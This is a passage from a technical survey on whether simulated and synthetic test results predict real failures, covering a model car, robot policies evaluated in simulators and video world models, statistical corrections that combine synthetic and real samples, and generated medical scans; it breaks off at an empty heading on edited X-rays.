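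There were three scenarios. The easy one had two obstacles on straight sections of a track in a robotics lab. The hard one, on the same track, had one obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it. The third used a differently shaped track in a larger room with a cluttered background, which was new to the end-to-end network. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

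| System and scenario | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
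| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Across all six rows, the car failed at similar rates in fully simulated runs (5 of 29) and physical runs (7 of 29), but never in the same scenario with the same software. All five simulated failures were therefore false alarms, and the simulation missed all seven physical failures. For the end-to-end network, the simulation gave false alarms in one room and missed failures in the other, so no single correction to the network's simulated failure rate would have worked in both rooms.

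Each comparison uses few runs. If the type of test made no difference, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur about once in 126 times, so the evidence for the false alarms is convincing. The split for the modular system's missed failures would occur about once in 13 times, and the split for those in the new room about once in 10. Mixed reality's match of 4 in 8 is also partly luck, since 4 failures in 8 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 16% and 84%. The collisions in mixed reality occurred at the same obstacle as the physical ones, while the two vehicle-in-the-loop failures occurred elsewhere on the track. This is better evidence that mixed reality reproduces physical failures than the matching count.

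### Sensing or movement?

Comparing the four tests also shows that the simulated images caused the end-to-end system's failures. The system still failed all five hard runs when a real car replaced the simulated one but the images remained simulated. When real images containing virtual obstacles replaced the simulated images, it failed none.

For the modular system, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car's failures in the hard scenario fell from 4 of 8 to none, and the difference between its path and the simulated one shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The real sensor had been detecting obstacles too late. The simulated sensor was too good to reproduce this delay, so the simulation missed the failures.

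The simulated and real cars also moved differently. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car had a left-turn radius of about 1 metre, while the real car's was 1.8 metres. The error for right turns was much smaller, and the researchers suspect that the virtual car was calibrated on right turns. These errors nearly vanished in the vehicle-in-the-loop test, as expected, because that test uses the real car.

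Mixed reality requires virtual obstacles to appear where real ones would. A single virtual obstacle 120 centimetres ahead overlapped well with a real one in the same place (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the overlap fell to 0.29 for two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres. The method still requires a physical car and a safe place to drive it. It suits obstacles better than weather, because adding snow changes the whole image and would leave little of the real camera data intact.

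### From a model car to a road car

Tests on the small car show that a simulator can both miss real failures and report false ones for the same software. The particular error rates are unlikely to carry over to road cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that their car lacks realistic suspension and weight distribution, that the tracks were simple, and that the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial tools. They expect similar problems of a different magnitude with full-size cars.

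The finding that sensing mattered more than movement is probably the least transferable. The simulator underestimated the small car's braking distance by 12%, or about 2 centimetres. A road car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop, so a 12% error would be nearly 7 metres. Tyre grip, load and road surface also matter far more at that speed. An engineer testing a road car can use the same method, replacing one simulated part at a time and checking whether the verdict changes, but has to repeat the measurements.

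### How often researchers compare verdicts

Few studies test whether simulated failures recur on physical vehicles and robots. Of the 235 studies in the October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76% propose some way to reduce the reality gap. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three report all four.

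The review doesn't count the studies that compared test verdicts with reality, but its figures suggest that there are few. Of the 235 studies, 34 report safety outcomes, mostly collision rates, and just 8 report how often the system passed or failed a test or had to be disengaged. Even those 8 may not have compared simulated verdicts with physical ones. Direct comparisons of simulation with reality appear in 132 studies, but many of these compared images or speeds. In 50 studies, the reference had real surroundings, sensing and control and included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.

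The reviewers also say they can't tell how many studies traced a difference in sensor data to a change in the car's behaviour and then to a different test verdict. Without that evidence, a developer who makes simulated images more realistic doesn't know whether any test result has become more trustworthy. The reviewers recommend publishing the full table of passes and failures in simulation and reality, and reporting routine scenarios separately from those close to the pass mark, where a small error is most likely to change the verdict.

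The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018. Car makers may have made many more comparisons and kept them private.

### Robots in a simulator

Researchers compare simulated and physical outcomes more often for robots that handle objects than for vehicles, perhaps because a robot arm that drops a can does little harm. The system under test is a *policy*, a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "close the drawer" into movements.

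*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. The researchers pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects and the arm, and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements. Six policies then attempted the same kinds of task in the simulator and on a real robot.

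The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.924. When the researchers instead predicted real success from how closely each policy's actions matched recorded human demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.308. The low correlation again reflects the weakness of fixed recordings, since a policy can match the demonstrations closely and still drift off course when it acts by itself. The 0.924 figure is somewhat inflated because one of the six policies had barely begun training and was easy to identify as bad.

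Li and colleagues also introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which penalises a wrong order more heavily if the policies really differ:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and N is the number of policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real attempts. A simulator that swaps the first two scores (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03, while one that swaps the last two scores (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much to someone choosing a policy. SIMPLER scored 0.056.

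Making only part of the scene realistic could make the simulation worse at predicting how policies rank on the real robot. In the drawer tasks, matching the real background and drawer texture but not the robot arm raised the MMRV, a measure of ranking error, from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching the arm as well lowered it to 0.050. The researchers suspect that a mismatch between parts of a scene confuses the policies, though they tested only three policies.

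The most persuasive result is a prediction the researchers made before running the physical test. In the simulator, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the texture of the robot's arm. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base lost more of its performance than the comparison policy.

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports that SIMPLER's results no longer correlate strongly with real-world performance for recent general-purpose policies. A high correlation for one set of policies may not hold for another, so developers have to check it again when the policies change.

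### Robots in generated video

Building a simulated kitchen takes a lot of work, and liquids and cloth are hard to simulate. Several groups instead use a *world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action based on the predicted images, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and physical robot trials at Google DeepMind. The simulator was the company's video model, Veo 2, further trained on robot data. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy performed five tasks with a two-armed robot, and people scored the generated videos. The study included more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, but success rates in simulation were lower than on the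 physical robot.

The researchers then used an image editor to change the scene, for example by adding a soft toy or a coloured cloth, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background would matter more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only a handful of conditions. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that they could hardly be ranked.

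The researchers also searched for dangerous behaviour. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed it on scissors lying on the keyboard. Both failures happened again when they staged the scenes with real props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards without endangering anyone, but not what share of predicted hazards are false alarms or what share of real hazards the world model misses.

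The generated episodes lasted only 8 seconds, and the model had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes objects that disintegrate or change shape after the robot touches them. Its automated judge has a separate score for such cases, so engineers can tell the world model's errors from the policy's.

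### When the world model expects success

Other world models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports this for both models it compares, though with only five real attempts per task and policy. A likely reason is that robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a video model received an instruction in which the robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. In the generated video, the robot lifts the carton cleanly, and nothing in the images looks wrong.

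*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures how often world models predict success for attempts that are known to have failed. After ordinary further training, a world model predicted success for 80% of 484 failed attempts in a robot benchmark. Training on additional failures, made by altering actions and checking the outcome, lowered this to between 30% and 43%. For a physical arm, the rate, measured automatically, was 90% after training on successes alone and 33% after training with the additional failures. Mistaking a third of failures for successes is still a lot for a safety test. This rate also can't be the only measure, because a model that always predicted failure would get the best possible score of 0%.

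Correlations with real success rates are often high despite such errors. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, with 20 real trials per policy. With so few trials, a measured success rate of 50% could be off by about 20 percentage points. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation rose from 0.602 to 0.885 when training included information about the physical state of the scene.

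*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies with 90 sessions each. But the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. The test shows that the model can predict the outcome of given actions, but it leaves out the feedback through which errors build up. To use it on a new policy, an engineer would first need to obtain that policy's actions. In the closed-loop tests of *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), by contrast, each policy chooses its actions based on the generated frames, so the same policy can act differently in different world models.

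Simulated tests may also give the right success rate but the wrong failures, as they did for the model car. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven world models with a reference, either a conventional simulator or a real robot. It checks whether policies make the same kinds of error in both, at the same stage of the task and under the same conditions. In one example, a policy fails while putting an object down in the reference but while carrying it in the world model. Even the world model that best matched the success rates did not reliably reproduce the failures. A developer could use such a model to choose between two policies, but might spend weeks improving how the robot carries objects when the problem is how it puts them down.

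### Driving companies' world models

Developers of self-driving cars have similar tools. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that the British company Wayve lists policy evaluation among the uses of GAIA-3, its driving world model. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors at once. These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and they are not evidence that simulated test results match real ones.

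According to the survey, a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a related point about recorded driving data. A world model may reproduce a recorded drive perfectly because the car stays on the recorded path. But once the software under test brakes earlier or changes lane, the model has to generate the new view and the reactions of other drivers, and neither can be checked against the recording.

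### Proof that a virtual test is credible

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has guidelines on assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. For example, a developer who has checked a simulator only on dry roads would need to justify trusting its results in snow.

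Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has a protocol that combines a check of the simulation model with physical verification tests. The protocol allows the simulated car to receive perfect information about its surroundings, known as idealised perception. This is reasonable for assessing how a car brakes or steers once it has detected an obstacle. But a simulation with idealised perception would not have revealed the modular system's failures in the hard scenario, because they disappeared when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles.

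It is still an open question how many physical comparisons are enough and which scenarios they should cover. The choice of scenarios can determine whether simulation and reality appear to agree. On the model car's easy track, both driving systems passed every run in all four kinds of test, so a developer who compared only those runs would have reported perfect agreement.

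## Estimating real failure rates from synthetic cases and a small real sample

Real tests are expensive, so an engineer usually has many synthetic results and few real ones. Suppose a car detector fails on 12% of 10,000 synthetic snowy streets. The engineer also has 200 real photographs of snowy streets, each paired with a synthetic version made in the same way as the 10,000. The detector fails on 36 of the real photographs (18%) and 26 of their synthetic versions (13%). The engineer can combine all of these results into a single estimate of the real failure rate.

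### Why a bigger synthetic set doesn't remove bias

The 12% has two kinds of error. *Sampling error* comes from testing a limited number of cases. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/N) for a failure rate p measured on N independent cases. At 12%, that is 3.2 percentage points with 100 cases, 0.3 with 10,000 and 0.03 with a million. *Bias* is the difference between the real failure rate and the rate that the generator's images would give in an unlimited test. If the generator's snow is easier to handle than real snow, testing more of its images doesn't reduce the bias.

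A larger synthetic set can make the result more misleading. With 100 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval around 12% would run from 5.6% to 18.4%, which includes the 18% from the real photographs. With 10,000 cases, it would run from 11.4% to 12.6%, which excludes the 18%.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) calculated confidence intervals from answers that GPT-3.5 gave while imitating respondents to a US election survey, treating the answers as if they were real. The intervals contained the real survey average in only 3% of 33 cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want uncertainty estimates to separate variation within a simulation from doubt about how well the simulation matches reality.

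### The difference estimator

Let Y be 1 if the detector fails on the real version of a case and 0 if it succeeds, and let S be the same for the synthetic version. The real failure rate is the average of Y, which we can split into two parts:

E[Y] = E[S] + E[Y − S]

This is true however bad the synthetic images are. The large synthetic set gives a precise estimate of the first part, and the pairs give an estimate of the second. With N synthetic cases and n pairs, the *difference estimator* is:

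estimate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

In 16 of the 200 pairs, the detector fails only on the real photograph, and in 6 it fails only on the synthetic version. The mean difference is (16 − 6)/200, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

The 10,000 cases and the 200 pairs are separate samples, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

The first term is 0.12 × 0.88/10,000, or about 0.00001. For the second, Y − S is 1 or −1 in 22 of the 200 pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 22/200 − 0.05² = 0.1075. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00054. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, about 2.3 percentage points. The 200 real photographs alone give a rate of 18% with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

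### Why the gain is small

The 10,000 synthetic images saved the engineer only about 69 real photographs, since about 269 real photographs alone would have given the same precision. Another million synthetic images would lower the standard error just from 2.34 to 2.32 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

The gain depends on how often the detector fails on both the real and the synthetic case in a pair. Every row of the table has 36 real failures and 26 synthetic failures, and only the number of pairs with both varies.

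| Both fail | Only real fails | Only synthetic fails | Standard error | Real photographs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 0 | 1.6 points | 595 |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 2.3 points | 269 |
| 16 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 points | 197 |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 3.6 points | 114 |

The synthetic versions understate the failure rate by 5 points in every row, so the size of the bias doesn't explain the differences between rows. A generator whose images are consistently too easy is still useful if the detector's failures on them reliably occur in real snow too. In the last row, real and synthetic failures are almost unrelated, and the corrected estimate is worse than one that ignores the synthetic images.

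A weight λ prevents this:

estimate = (λ/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λSᵢ)

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance as λ = Cov(Y, S) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(S)). In the original example, λ is 0.66, which gives an estimated failure rate of 17.3% with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. When real and synthetic failures are unrelated, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real photographs.

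With the best weight and unlimited synthetic cases, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the real sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. In the example, ρ is 0.59. Halving the number of real photographs needed would require a ρ of 0.71, and cutting it to a tenth would require 0.95.

### Gains in robot and driving tests

In practice, correlations range from almost perfect to zero. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that put objects into a box, both physically and in simulation. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.59, as in the snow example, adding about 2,100 simulated trials reduced the number of physical trials needed by just over 20%. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05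 and the simulated trials saved no physical ones. Most of the simulator's predictive value seems to have come from one position being harder than the others.

They also reduced noise in the pairs without running more physical trials. For each physical trial, they ran 20 simulated ones with slightly different starting positions and averaged their scores. The engineer could likewise generate several versions of each snowy street and use the share on which the detector fails, but would have to do this for the large synthetic set as well.

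At the other extreme, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator at NVIDIA that reconstructs recorded drives. The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, probably because each simulation started from a recording of the same drive. Combining 138 pairs of real and simulated drives with 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 real drives.

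For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator hardly helped. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small network that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the robot's instructions. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. With those pairs included, the variances they report imply a figure of about 6%.

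### Synthetic labels and synthetic inputs

Much of the research on this kind of correction concerns a different problem, where the inputs are real and only the labels are synthetic. For example, an engineer with 10,000 real but unlabelled photographs of snow could have a second model mark the cars, then use those marks to score the detector. A small set of photographs labelled by humans then shows how far off the scores are. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

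The "synthetic data" in the subtitle of *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) also refers to synthetic labels. In one experiment, Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet from a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, using each classifier's own confidence as a guess at whether it was right. This increased the effective sample size by about 50%, so 100 labelled photographs gave the precision of about 150. The gain was similar for models that predict the effects of protein mutations, and 20% to 25% for comparisons of chatbots in which GPT-4o mini stood in for human voters.

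Dorner and colleagues proved that if the model that supplies the labels is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. They also showed that high agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias. In the snow example, the real and synthetic results agree in 89% of pairs, but the synthetic rate could still be up to 11 points too high or too low.

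The algebra is the same for synthetic inputs, but a generator can get the mix of streets and weather wrong as well as the labels. In a representative collection of unlabelled photographs, only the labels are in doubt. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that the methods with statistical guarantees cover limited settings, and that most of them fill gaps in real records instead of adding fully synthetic ones.

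*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using fully synthetic texts to estimate relationships such as the effect of hedging words on how polite a request sounds. GPT-4o wrote each synthetic text using one particular real text as its example, so the synthetic and real texts were correlated. When few texts had human labels, the method cut the mean squared error by more than half in some tasks, whereas synthetic data alone gave heavily biased answers. This is a reason to generate each synthetic street image from a particular real scene instead of from a general description such as "a snowy road".

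### What the correction assumes

The pairs and the large synthetic set must come from the same population of cases. If the 200 pairs show quiet suburbs and the 10,000 synthetic images show city centres, the engineer would be applying a 5-point correction measured in suburbs to city centres. The engineer can partly check for this by comparing the synthetic failure rates, which are 13% in the pairs and 12% in the large set. The 1-point difference is well within the sampling error of about 2.4 points. A rate of 25% in the pairs would have strongly suggested that the two sets came from different populations.

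Badithela and colleagues meet this condition only approximately. Their paired trials used about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated trials used objects from an online library. They removed library objects with no real counterpart in category or shape, but the rest may have been easier or harder to grasp than the physical ones.

The two images in a pair don't have to match perfectly, though. The average of Y − S doesn't depend on which real image is paired with which synthetic one, so poor matching makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The engineer could pair a real snow photograph from ACDC with an edited version of the clear-day view of the same place, even though the traffic differs. The large synthetic set would then have to consist of clear-day photographs edited in the same way.

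Labels on the real photographs must be correct, because any error in them directly affects the estimate. Suppose a labeller marked snowdrifts as cars in 4 real photographs, and the detector was wrongly counted as failing when it ignored them. Without these 4 false failures, the corrected rate would be 15% instead of 17%. Wrong labels on synthetic images matter less, because the correction removes their effect on average if the editor erases cars equally often in the pairs and in the large set. But fixing the synthetic labels only in the pairs will bias the result.

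The correction is unreliable if the engineer tunes the generator on the pairs used to calculate it. Suppose the engineer adjusts the generator until the detector fails on 36 of the 200 synthetic versions, the same number as in the real photographs. The mean difference is then zero, so the corrected rate equals the new synthetic rate, even if the adjustment works only on those 200 streets. Setting aside half of the pairs for tuning avoids this, but unless tuning improves the agreement between real and synthetic results, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, which is larger than it would be with the 200 real photographs alone.

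The standard errors are also less reliable when there are few pairs. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. That study estimated relationships between several variables, which is harder than estimating a single failure rate, but 200 pairs with only 22 disagreements is still little data.

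### Conditions missing from the real sample

Suppose a tenth of the target environment is snow at night, and all 200 pairs show daylight. The real failure rate is 5 points above the synthetic one in daylight and 35 points above it in snow at night. The true average difference is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8 points, so the real failure rate is 20%. The difference estimator still gives about 17%, and adding more daylight pairs would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

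The error is much larger for night driving alone. If the detector fails on 20% of synthetic night scenes, the daylight correction gives an estimate of 25%, but the true rate is 55%. The daylight pairs and the synthetic night scenes would not reveal this error.

Random sampling can still miss rare conditions. A condition that makes up 1% of cases has about a 13% chance of being absent from 200 randomly chosen pairs, and even if it appears, two or three examples provide little information about it. Boyeau and colleagues offer a version of their method for labelled data with the wrong mix of cases, but reweighting can't help with a condition that has no real examples. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates only averages, so it could miss rare but dangerous failures.

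The engineer could choose real tests in poorly covered conditions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that does this and also favours cases where it predicts severe failures. The method is designed to find many different failures with few real tests. The share of failures among these cases is not an estimate of the overall failure rate.

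### Small groups and shifted populations

When a group has very few real records, another option is to train a generator on the whole real test set, use it to produce more records for that group, and run the fixed model on them. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues call this 3S Testing in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023). In one sample of census records, the smallest group, older Black people, had only 2 real records.

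An accuracy estimate from two records is unbiased but almost useless. Using the generator gives a more stable estimate, but it relies on the assumption that patterns in the rest of the data also apply to the small group, which may introduce bias. In five medical and financial datasets, the added stability usually outweighed the bias. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error in estimated accuracy was 11.9 points with 3S and 20.3 points with the real records alone. An error of 12 points is still far too large to show that a model is equally accurate for such groups.

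To estimate the uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators on the same data from different random starting points and test the model on records from each. If K generators give accuracies A₁ to A_K, the interval is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations:

mean = (1/K) Σ Aₖ,  variance = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (Aₖ − mean)²

Suppose five generators give accuracies of 75%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 84%. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 3.7 points, so the interval runs from about 73% to 87%. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real data and contained the true accuracy more often.

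The spread doesn't reveal errors that all the generators share. They have the same design and are trained on the same records, so if the two older people in the data are unusual, all five may lead to the same wrong estimate. They might also all break the same domain rule. The difference estimator corrects such errors because it compares synthetic results with real ones, but it needs enough real cases from the group. Van Breugel and colleagues used a single generator in their other experiments to keep the comparison fair, so the 11.9-point result lacks this measure of uncertainty.

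Developers who use several generators can also train a model on one generator's data and test it on data from the others. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that this overestimates the model's real performance less than testing it on data from the same generator.

3S can also simulate a shifted population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers and a generator on US cancer records, then estimated how the classifiers would perform on British patients. They took the values of a few characteristics, such as age and cancer stage, from the British data and had the generator fill in the rest. The average error in estimated accuracy was about 2 points, compared with about 25 points when they used the US test results.

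This works only if the remaining characteristics depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. The researchers couldn't have checked this from the US records alone. They knew the method had worked because they had the full British data. In another experiment, they shifted one characteristic at a time. 3S had the lowest average error on all five datasets, but for large downward shifts on the US cancer records, shifting the values in the real data gave better estimates (an error of 2.6 points, against 5.5 for 3S).

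### When there are no real cases at all

For a condition with no real data, Tan and Zrnic propose using earlier tests that had both real and synthetic results. The engineer subtracts the synthetic failure rate from the real rate in each test, then sets aside the most extreme gaps. Adding the smallest and largest remaining gaps to the new synthetic rate gives an interval for the real rate. With 39 earlier tests, a 90% interval uses the second-smallest and second-largest gaps. If these are 1 and 9 percentage points, a new synthetic failure rate of 12% gives an interval from 13% to 21%.

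In the survey example, a more cautious version of this method raised the share of intervals containing the real average from 3% to 97%, but the intervals were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale. Tan and Zrnic also estimated how often people preferred each of 73 AI models' answers, using an automated judge's votes in place of human ones. Treating these votes as human produced intervals that contained the true rate for only 19% of the models. The corrected intervals contained it for 92%, close to the intended 90%, and were about 3 points wide.

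The guarantee requires the new test to be *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, which roughly means it could have been any one of them. An engineer who has tested many similar detectors on both synthetic and real snow might reasonably assume this for the next detector. A 90% interval needs at least 19 earlier tests, because the method gives an interval with no limits when there are fewer.

The gap is much harder to estimate for a new kind of weather. ACDC covers only four conditions, far fewer than 19. Engineers also tend to use synthetic data because a condition is unusually rare or severe, so its gap could easily be larger than any they have measured.

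## Generated scans as test data for medical imaging models

Medical scans are harder to check than street photographs, where almost anyone can see whether an editor has removed a car. The detail that decides a diagnosis can be tiny, and only a specialist may recognise it. A nodule 10 pixels wide covers about 0.03% of a 512 × 512 chest X-ray. A generator could reproduce the ribs, heart and lungs exactly but erase the nodule, which would make the label wrong. *MedGAN* (2018), which describes a network for converting one kind of scan into another, warns that small structures can greatly change what a scan reveals about a patient.

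### Tumours that appear and disappear

Doctors often take several types of MRI scan of the same brain, such as FLAIR and T1, which show tissue with different contrast. An engineer with labelled FLAIR scans who needs to test a system that reads T1 scans might keep the labels and convert the scans with a translator, a network that turns one type into the other. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that a translator can add or remove tumours, depending on the mix of images in its training set.

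One study used 1,700 pairs of simulated FLAIR and T1 brain images, half of them with tumours. It trained three types of model to translate FLAIR images into T1 images, training each type 11 times and raising the share of tumour images in the T1 training set from 0% to 100% across the runs. All 33 models then translated the same 300 unseen FLAIR images, and a separate classifier checked the results for tumours.

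CycleGAN, a popular translator that learns from unpaired images, produced a larger share of images with tumours when more of the T1 training images showed tumours. A translator that preserved the diagnosis would have produced the same share regardless of the T1 training set. When the T1 training images were all healthy, CycleGAN removed tumours, and when they all showed tumours, it added tumours to healthy brains.

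The cause is the training loss. CycleGAN trains a translator f together with a discriminator D, a network that estimates the probability that an image is a real T1 scan. The discriminator learns to maximise:

E[log D(b)] + E[log(1 − D(f(a)))]

Here b is a real T1 image and a is a FLAIR image. The translator learns to maximize D(f(a)), and this part of the loss does not compare f(a) with a.

Suppose the translator produces flawless T1 images and keeps every tumour. Half of its images then show tumours, but only 10% of the real T1 images do. For a tumour image, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, that the image is real. For a healthy image, it gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. The translator can therefore improve its score by erasing tumours until only 10% of its images show one.

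CycleGAN also has a second network that translates the image back to FLAIR, and it penalises any difference from the original. This should discourage the translator from erasing tumours, because the second network would have to restore them. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the translator can hide the information needed to restore them elsewhere in the image.

The second type of translator was trained on matched pairs, and its discriminator received both images of each pair. The share of tumours in its output was more stable, but its pixel errors still varied with the training mix. The third type had no discriminator and minimised the average pixel difference from the real T1 image. It was the least biased, and failed mainly on tumour images when its training set contained no tumours.

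The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact shares are uncertain. It also missed changes in tumour size in some images that it classified correctly. Training sets with no tumours or only tumours are extreme, but the same pressure exists whenever the two collections come from patients with different rates of disease.

Cohen and colleagues advised against letting doctors interpret translated scans, but they did not discourage using them as extra training data. Testing a model on translated scans is more like a doctor interpreting them than like training, because each wrong label directly changes the result.

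### Checking that edits preserve anatomy

Later researchers tested more directly whether a generator preserves the rest of the scan. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes a method that removes lesions from brain scans. To measure unwanted changes to healthy tissue, the researchers use artificial lesions, so the true healthy image is known. They run the same segmentation program on the true and generated healthy images and compare the outlines of the brain regions. For patients with real strokes, no healthy original exists, so the researchers check how well the difference between the scan and its generated healthy version reveals the lesion.

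*Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026) tests a generator that predicts how a breast scan would look after an injection of contrast agent. Two breast radiology fellows rated 130 real and 130 generated images. The mix of lesion shapes did not differ significantly between the two sets (p = 0.468), but the fellows recognised generated images better than chance.

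That comparison covers each set as a whole. If the generator turned ten round lesions into irregular ones and ten irregular lesions into round ones, the mix of shapes would stay the same even though 20 lesions had changed. An engineer who wants to reuse the labels would have to compare each generated image with the real scan of the same patient.

### Masks that limit an edit

Generators also learn which things usually appear together. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. Most X-rays with a drain therefore show a pneumothorax too, and an image-editing model prompted to remove the pneumothorax may also remove the drain. That would spoil a test of whether a classifier detects the pneumothorax or just the drain.

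In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used LANCE, an earlier editor that follows only a text instruction, to remove signs of COVID-19. LANCE also altered the markers that show the left and right sides of the body. Another editor, DiffEdit, chooses the area to edit by itself, and the area it chose often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain.

RadEdit instead uses two masks. The edit mask covers what should change, such as the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers what must not, such as the drain. The method works as follows:

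1. Add noise to the X-ray in steps, recording each noisy version x̂.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, applying the text instruction only inside the edit mask.
3. After each step, restore the recorded version inside the keep mask.

The third step is:

xₜ₋₁ ← m_keep · x̂ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m_keep) · xₜ₋₁

The keep mask m_keep is 1 where the image must stay the same and 0 elsewhere. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit. The masks cannot fully separate two features that overlap, and Pérez-García and colleagues assume such overlap is rare.

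To remove poor edits, a filter then compares the change in the image's embedding with the change in its description's embedding, and discards the edit if the two point in sufficiently different directions. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that the filter relies on a model that may be biased, and that it doesn't detect the kinds of fault they found in LANCE and DiffEdit.

### Stress tests with edited X-rays

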